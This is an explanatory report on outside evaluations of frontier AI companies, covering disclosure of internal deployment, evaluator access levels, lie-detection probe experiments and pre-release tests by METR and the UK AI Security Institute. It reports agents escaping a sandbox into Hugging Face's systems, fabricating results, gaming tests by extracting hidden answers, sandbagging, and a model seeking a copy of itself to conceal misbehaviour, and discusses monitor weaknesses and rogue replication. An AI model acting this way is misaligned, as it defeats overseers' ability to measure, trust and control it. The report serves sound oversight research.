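# Independent investigations of AI companies: what they have made public about catastrophic risk, and their limits

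## What AI companies keep private and who examines it

In an independent investigation of an AI company, outsiders examine the company's models and practices and form their own conclusions. Many of these investigations concern catastrophic risk, such as the chance that advanced AI helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack or that people lose control of it. The few companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, hold much of the evidence about this risk. Since 2023, and far more since 2025, independent evaluators have obtained some of this evidence and published findings from it.

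Early outside scrutiny focused on models just before their public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post from a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI, argues that testing then is too late for some risks, because staff may already have used the model for months. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because they mostly endanger the buyer, but a powerful model can harm people who never use it while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it themselves. An employee could misuse it. AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks by running code and using tools over many steps, could pursue goals nobody intended, sabotage research or copy themselves off the company's machines. METR called release tests necessary but insufficient,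 and asked for tests before widespread internal use, tighter security and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

When METR wrote that, the danger from agents inside a company was mostly a forecast, but in July 2026 it happened. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI models, including an unreleased research prototype, broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. A test of the prototype just before its release would have come after the break-in.

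*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that drug companies must give the US regulator detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, so officials can examine a product long before it goes on sale. Governments and the public generally get no such information about AI that a company uses in-house.

### What stays inside

Companies and their outside testers guard the abilities of unreleased models most closely. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers on an evaluation may know which company's model they are testing, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". The company decides when to tell the public what a model can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that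 before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a significant leap in cyber capabilities.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluator Apollo Research, predicts that companies will use the world's most advanced AI systems internally first. OpenAI has said that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. This shows that AI helps to build its successors, but not how long the agents run without anyone steering them, or what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report both. They also count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work such as AI research, even when customers can use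 it too. Narrower definitions cover only systems that nobody outside the company can use, so a model would no longer count once it was released, even if it kept doing the same work inside the company.

Outsiders can rarely judge the quality of a company's monitoring, the software and staff that watch what its internal agents do. That quality matters a great deal if an agent misbehaves. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

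Training methods matter because much of what evaluators know about a model's intentions comes from its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. If a company had trained that text to look presentable, it would be poor evidence. Nobody can tell from using the finished product whether this happened, so METR asked the companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. This is the companies' own statement, which is weaker than a finding. METR also concluded, from information on the models' architecture, that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down.

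The fifth kind is incidents. METR's report on those four companies documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a test environment or fabricating results. Some cases came from METR's own tests and some from public documents such as system cards, which companies publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The companies had reported others to METR privately, and these would probably have stayed unknown to the public without outside access.

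The last subject is how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic has said that its staff saw a mean productivity gain of four times from using Mythos Preview. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools in early 2026 and found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, though it doubted even that. The two figures may differ because Anthropic had a better model, because the questions differed, or because people overestimated their own gains. An outsider would need Anthropic's underlying records to tell which explanation is right.

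### What disclosure would do, and what it could damage

Charnock and colleagues, four researchers at MATS Research in Berkeley, go through the benefits and harms of disclosing most of this. On capabilities and pace, they argue that openness would give early warning. Scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research, or the share of computing power that a company gives to its internal models, would let outsiders notice a jump before it shows up in a product. But rivals would also learn about the company's research strategy from these figures, and perhaps even about a large training run long before release. A visible shift of computing power towards internal research could also push competitors to speed up their own. They suggest publishing after a short delay, or publishing rough, normalised figures and giving the exact ones only to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality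 agreements. A delay protects a product launch well enough, but it makes the warning less useful because outsiders need it early.

Information about how companies use AI internally helps show how severe an accident could be. An agent that drafts emails and one that generates training data for the next model can both go wrong, but only the second could pass its faults on to that model. Companies worry that disclosure would expose their workflows, and that admitting agents run unsupervised for long stretches would look bad. High-level summaries address the first worry, but the paper acknowledges that they do little for the second, since a regulator may still dislike what it reads.

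The most serious objection to disclosure is security, which mainly concerns monitoring. A detailed account of how a company watches its agents would help an attacker get past the safeguards, and could help a misaligned model do the same. Charnock and colleagues separate such safeguards from the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which they think companies can generally describe without exposing specific weaknesses. That seems right on security, though training methods are also trade secrets. For safeguards, they propose that companies publish a high-level account and share the rest securely with trusted outsiders, who may find holes the company missed. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this with government testers in Britain and the United States. The testers received non-public versions of the companies' classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests or answers) and found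 weaknesses, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the classifiers.

Disclosing incidents and details of internal governance would show how often things go wrong and how badly. Embarrassment alone is a poor reason for secrecy. A better one is that a company that must publish whatever it finds may stop looking so hard. Companies could also defend their own rules by pointing to published accounts of a rival with looser ones. Charnock and colleagues answer that reviewers can agree to keep unflattering findings confidential, which makes companies more willing to open up. This may well improve safety inside the company, but the public learns nothing new, and the findings that a company most wants to keep confidential may be the most informative about the risk.

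### Who could receive it

Their general solution is to give the public a summary and give regulators and trusted third parties the detail. The summary is redacted where necessary, meaning that information is removed before publication, usually at the company's request. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) had already described a growing consensus for reporting safety information to trusted actors in government and industry. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add a company's own board and executives to those who should see an auditor's full report.

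Some disclosure is becoming a legal requirement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and New York's RAISE Act will require confidential quarterly summaries too. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to describe how they use a model to develop and oversee other models. But neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a company must disclose about internal deployment, and SB 53 does not directly require an outside evaluator.

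Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they consider useful and cheap:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- how far internal models differ in ability from public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what methods

They want an update every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. None of the four asks what has actually gone wrong.

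A larger gap is that readers cannot check such a report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company could understate its risks, but think it has little incentive to, because the law creates a written record that could later embarrass it. That deters a company only if someone eventually learns the truth, which for most of the information above requires access. Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone cannot justify trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent experts to examine those details in private and publish conclusions, as financial auditors do. Some of them work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could do this work, so they have a stake in the proposal. The argument holds up regardless, because it follows from the confidentiality that companies themselves insist on.

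### The examiners and who pays them

METR has published more of these investigations than any other body discussed here. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit under its present name in December 2023. It is funded mostly by donations from foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, with a small part of its income coming from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies, but it does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

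*Clarifying METR's auditing role* called METR's early evaluations informal pilots and said METR had no formal arrangements or access commitments. By early 2026 METR had pilot agreements in writing with four companies, but companies still take part by choice. METR lists 22 risk assessments and marks 19 of them as partnerships. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

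Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is untrustworthy, has so far gained access largely alongside METR. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, a Redwood researcher worked on OpenAI's premises as METR's contractor, according to the opening of METR's report as reposted by beSpacific (2026). Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, which is called scheming. Redwood and Apollo both started on philanthropic grants.

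The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and runs on public money, so it does not depend on funding from donors or the companies. Its access has depended on promises rather than legal powers. Several developers committed to give the UK government "early or priority access" to models for safety research. The remaining examiners are commercial firms, including the consultancy Accenture. An examiner paid by the company it examines has a reason to please that company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want someone to find other ways to pay them.

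None of these bodies can compel a company to share its internal records. After the Hugging Face incident, two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, the only people who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent, and that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise. One reader of the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that future access and free tokens depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Losing the free tokens would matter less than losing access, because an organisation with $71 million in commitments could pay for released models but could not buy an unreleased model or a company's internal records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected how METR designed its study of the four companies.

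Readers can at least look for a redaction summary statement, in which the evaluator states whether anything removed was important to its conclusions. Evaluators also often refer to transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, messages and actions during a task, and to risk reports, in which a company argues how large the risks from its own models are. The table lists one METR investigation of each main kind and what that kind lets an outsider see.

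| Kind of investigation | Example | What the evaluator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | One model, through access the company grants |
| Review of a company's risk report | Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | The report, existing internal documents and answers to questions |
| Assessment across companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, May 2026 | The most capable internal models with their chains of thought, and private information on use, monitoring and pace |
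| Embedded evaluator, working inside the company | Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | Internal systems in operation |
| Investigation after an incident | Hugging Face, August 2026 | Agents' behaviour and reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July |
| Review of evidence on research pace | Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | The company's case about how far AI speeds up its own research |
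| Work without the company's consent | DeepSeek-R1, March 2025 | Released models and public information |

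## How much an outside examiner needs to see

An examiner who wants to know whether a model can write a working cyberattack may only need to use the model. One who wants to know whether the company followed its own rules before releasing it could use the model for a year and never find out. Companies and evaluators usually describe access to the model itself as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define these terms and weigh up each kind of access. (This is a different paper from the one on disclosing internal deployment.)

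### From prompts to staff interviews

With black-box access, an examiner sends the model prompts and reads its answers, sometimes with the chain of thought, but sees nothing of its inner workings. The examiner can still get much more access than a customer, because the company may supply a version that it never trained to refuse harmful requests, and may switch off the classifiers that block them. Black-box access suits a question like "can this model write working exploit code?", because one success shows that it can. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since a better prompt might have worked. Black-box access is also a poor way to find out whether a model has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

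Grey-box access also lets an examiner see some of the model's internals and change the model in some ways. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a grey-box examiner can read those probabilities. This lets them estimate how likely a rare harmful answer is without generating thousands of samples to find one. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) to test whether a determined user could bring out an ability it does not normally show. If fine-tuning reveals no such ability, the examiner still does not know whether the model lacks it or is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

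White-box access lets an examiner see a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and its gradients, which show how a small change to any internal number would change the output. The examiner can check whether the model's activations match a pattern that usually accompanies false statements when it denies having some ability. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evidence that such methods uncover hidden behaviour comes from open models, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed one. Even complete access to one model cannot show whether the company is running another with fewer safeguards on its own servers.

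Researchers define these access labels differently. Brundage and colleagues list logits, the raw scores a model converts into word probabilities, alongside black-box access at their lowest level, whereas Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box. Someone reading an evaluation should therefore look for a list of what the evaluator had access to.

To answer questions about the company, an examiner needs other material: training and testing logs, records of computing power, incident reports, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. With this material, the examiner can check whether the company followed its release checklist or did a large training run that nobody mentioned, but cannot establish what a skilled user could do with a model. Records can also be incomplete or slanted, which is one reason to interview staff, who know who writes the documents and under what pressures.

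Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be correct about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor may approve the flagship product without examining an internal tool that has much broader permissions, or the company may connect the audited model to a new tool a week later. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may contribute to harm once software chains many of its actions together. Safeguards on a public service offer little protection if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server.

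### Trading access against data and computing power

Evaluators tend to ask for more access and companies tend to resist, but earlier research had mostly not compared the benefits of access with those of other resources. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) replaced the human examiner with a probe, a small neural network that takes in information from the model under audit and outputs a verdict. They varied three resources together: access to the model's internals, data (how many queries the examiner can make) and compute (the number of adjustable parameters in the probe).

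For each combination of resources, the researchers trained a probe on cases with known answers and scored it on held-back cases. When they added access to another layer of the model, they froze the existing probe and trained a new block to read that layer. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers, each of which makes a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers, one of them marking which of two groups a case belongs to. The probe had to estimate the gap between the groups' average predictions, and was scored on the average size of its error. If a classifier predicts yes for 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. More queries, within a range of 4 to 100, cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Giving the probe access to the classifier's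 internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends on the classifier's outputs, so an examiner mainly needs to see enough of them.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this and chose substitute inputs that resembled the original and gave similar confidence but flipped the prediction. They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection 1. With only the yes-or-no predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute it had. Adding access to the raw score behind the prediction raised the result by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output then raised it by 0.06, the middle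 layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The total is roughly 0.69, which is far from reliable, though the average includes probes that had just one query per model. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, but more compute rarely did.

The value of access also depended on how careful the cheating was. When the researchers chose substitute inputs only for their closeness to the original, the substitutes fell near the classifier's boundary between yes and no. An examiner could then detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score, without seeing the hidden layers. The experiment did not test a developer who also fabricates the internal readings.

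The lie task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In each transcript, a separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then a user asks whether a simple statement is true. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model gets that statement right under neutral conditions. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table shows average AUROC for the largest probe.

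| Model | 3,000 transcripts, reply text only | 3,000 transcripts, plus word probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Most of the gain came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each layer added after that contributed 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, averaged over the four models.

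In these tests, an examiner who can see one of a model's hidden layers needs fewer transcripts to reach the same score, but how many fewer depends on the model and the score. For Mistral, 180 transcripts with one hidden layer score 0.884, and 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities score 0.883, so access to the layer replaces about 2,800 transcripts. At a score of about 0.85, 100 Mistral transcripts with the layer match roughly 1,000 without it. For Gemma, 100 with a layer do about as well as 3,000 without. For Llama and Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer still score lower than 100 with one, so the trade-off can't be calculated within the range tested.

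These high scores fell when Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In another test, the lie was a multiple-choice answer that differed from the one the model gives under neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral did best on this test with word probabilities (0.57 and 0.56) and did no better than chance when all the hidden layers were added (0.49 and 0.47). When probes had access to hidden layers, training them on more transcripts also made results on new lies slightly worse on average. A plausible explanation is that the hidden layers partly reflect the instruction to lie, and the probes learned to detect the instruction. Access still helped with some new lies. On denials of knowledge, the score for Qwen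 rose from 0.63 with text alone to 0.87 with every layer.

### What carries over to real audits

In a real audit, the auditor should decide what to test for before negotiating access. An auditor measuring a fairness gap hardly needs access to hidden layers, but one checking for swapped answers needs more than the predictions alone. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. A company that refuses access to its model's internals could then offer more queries instead, which would be a fair trade for some purposes.

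The rates do not carry over to real audits. The researchers had every level of access and knew the right answers, and they needed both to train the probes. An auditor could produce labelled examples of simple factual lies by telling a model to lie, but could not do that for an objective nobody has noticed. The experiments also left out logs, internal documents, weights and training data, and none of the three tasks measures a dangerous capability. The experiments therefore do not show how many extra queries would make up for a missing incident report, and probably no number would. A lack of query access matters too. Goyal and colleagues note that after the Hugging Face incident, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

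*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes an auditing game from 2025 that comes closer to a search for something unknown. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it prompts through an interface did not. This is stronger evidence for deep access than anything in the lie experiment. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, and the comparison alone does not show which mattered. If it was the training data, examiners should ask companies for records of how they trained a model, which companies could provide without giving access to its internals.

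### Levels of access and levels of confidence

Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate from access to the model. The information covers training data, the set-up in which the company deploys the model, its internal test results and its safety measures, and a company can share each in more or less detail. For internal tests, the least it can offer is a bare assertion about what it found, and the most is full reports with transcripts. They combine model access, information and time into three levels:

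- Access Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates or low-risk models.
- Access Level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for significant jumps in capability.
- Access Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that hangs on the results.

The levels are meant to specify the "appropriate" access that the European code of practice calls for but does not describe in detail. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues include that minimum even at Level 1. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues call Level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. That seems right for the model access, since companies have already offered most of its parts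 separately. Time may be harder to get, because longer evaluations can delay a release.

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels cover the whole company as well as its models.

| Level | Time | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, some internal information | Abilities that take skilled prompting to bring out, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
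| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
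| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The higher levels in this table differ from the lower ones more in how little the auditor has to take the company's word than in how deeply the auditor sees into a model. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no sign in three weeks that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, while accepting most of what the company says about how it built and uses that system. AAL-2 auditors check much more for themselves, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they guessed that AAL-3 might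 be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

### Whether more access is always better

More data can make up for shallower access only when that access already reveals some trace of what the examiner is looking for, as the wording of a lie often does. Charnock and colleagues write that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". This conflicts less than it seems to with the idea of an exchange rate between data and access, because they have in mind cases like backdoors, which are very hard to find from outputs even for someone who has the full training data. In the manipulation task, too, no number of yes-or-no predictions made up for the missing internals.

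The lie probes show that extra access can make an audit worse. In principle an examiner can always ignore the hidden layers, so the harm comes from how they use them, but it is hard to know when to ignore them. The probes did very well on the kinds of lies they were trained on, and an examiner with no examples of other kinds would have had no warning that the probes might fail on those.

The risk of leaks gives companies a better reason to limit access. Details of their safeguards could get out, and so could trade secrets, since someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out parts of its architecture. An evaluator who works with several companies may also accidentally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire, and using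 confidentiality agreements.

Extra access also does little to help an evaluator who has no time to use it. A small team is unlikely to read all of a company's internal test reports or design new white-box methods in a week. Access to the model's word probabilities would help such a team more, because it allows firmer estimates from fewer samples.

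## Tests of models before release

An evaluator who tests a model just before its release often has two weeks or less. METR lists 12 tests of specific models that it ran with the developer's cooperation, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. With GPT-5 in August 2025, METR also began asking OpenAI questions that testing could not answer.

### How a test runs

METR's account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, describes the process day by day. METR wanted to know whether this model, or anything OpenAI was likely to develop in the next six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times faster or carry out rogue replication. In rogue replication, an AI system gets and keeps the resources it needs to run without humans and evades attempts to shut it down. METR thinks the risk of an AI takeover is probably low as long as models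 have neither capability.

On 4 November OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development), and a day later it let METR read its chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a newer checkpoint on 7 November and confirmed on 11 November that this was the final one. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and said that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on 14 November. It published its findings on 19 November.

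The tests consisted of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. To measure how hard the tasks are for people, METR timed human contractors on most of them. It then had the model attempt the tasks through a scaffold, software that lets a model run commands and see the results. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon.

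METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. This means that the model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person that long, not that the model itself works for that long. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. But much of the uncertainty comes from METR's choice of tasks, which affects all models in a similar way, so the comparison with GPT-5 is more reliable than either estimate alone. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was only about 30 minutes.

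METR then looked for reasons the result might be too low. It allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and saw little improvement beyond 5 million. OpenAI's own Codex scaffold did worse than METR's, with an estimated horizon below an hour. Seven tasks had faults, and excluding them raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, but it raised GPT-5's by the same proportion.

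Evaluators also review transcripts of test runs. METR had GPT-5 check 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and METR staff read those, decided that 14 were real cases of cheating, and marked them as failures. METR also checked 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs that the model was sandbagging or tampering with the tests. An automated monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier trial, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could have missed some. METR called its evidence on this point weak.

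METR ended its analysis with a forecast. It estimated a range of growth rates from OpenAI's earlier models, assumed that OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model 60 days before release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, assuming that no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power broke the trend. METR believed that even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what either danger required, partly because agents tend to do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

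OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information.

### What the assurance checklist adds

METR cannot tell from transcripts whether a company trained a model to keep its plans out of its chain of thought, so it sends the company an assurance checklist of questions about the model and the company. The answers affect the risk assessment. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

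OpenAI said it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. An outside tester cannot rule out that the company has better methods it has not shared.

OpenAI also said that it was not relying on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. This matters because even a model with modest abilities could do serious damage if it ran the company's safety checks. OpenAI gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the forecast. METR used this information to settle on its 20-hour limit, so the public cannot check that part of the reasoning.

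METR assumed that these statements were true and did not verify any of them. The checklist is still better than leaving the assumptions unstated, because OpenAI's answers are now on record and a former employee or a later investigation could show that one was false. But a company has wide latitude in interpreting words such as "drastically", "critical" and "some", and it can answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody asked about.

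The table shows how METR's access and published findings changed over four tests.

| Model | What METR received | What METR published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Reasoning that it could check with an AI monitor, answers to the first checklist | A horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and a finding that deliberate underperformance was unlikely |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two checkpoints with readable reasoning, answers to the checklist | A horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and a forecast of low risk for six months |
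| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model and a "railfree" version, raw chain of thought, answers to an updated questionnaire, reports of internal incidents | Three estimates of the horizon, all of which it considered unreliable |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Ten business days of access for testing | A short summary about the model's effect on AI research |

### How cheating spoiled the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

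Cheating was a minor problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it made the main result for GPT-5.6 Sol unusable. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. In its trial submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

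METR then had to decide how to score those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 2 hours 42 minutes | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard | Not reported | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | About 3 hours 48 minutes | Over 270 hours |

Each choice rests on a different assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to solve the task, when it may have found a shortcut first. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it never showed. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

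Another problem with the highest estimate, 270 hours, is that it depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve at lengths beyond those of METR's tasks. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* noted that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons take people 8 hours or less. Once a model appears to succeed at nearly all of them, few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

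METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. The standard method's figure of 11.3 hours looks unremarkable because it is roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. But METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so even this figure partly reflects how METR wrote the test.

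METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but much of the evidence for it came from OpenAI itself.

The cheating was also evidence about the model's behaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported overt misbehaviour, because OpenAI would then probably also detect worse tendencies, such as seeking power. This holds only if the worse tendencies would be as easy to detect. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR acknowledged that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

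### A narrower test of Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) examined whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of problems in conceptual argument. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify that Anthropic had met any threshold in its own policies. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

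Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing was consistent with this. Given what METR had left out of its remit, that testing does not amount to confirmation.

The second question was hard to answer by testing the model because most of the evidence about Anthropic's past progress was in the company's own records. METR later examined such records in a separate investigation and estimated the speed-up at around two times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

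### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release, and much of its published work concerns cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but considered too dangerous for general release. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find and exploit a weakness in a system. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

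Isolated challenges do not show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One, called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that the model averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

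A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise on "The Last Ones" from the earlier checkpoint's three to six. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence of a real change because no model had finished that range before.

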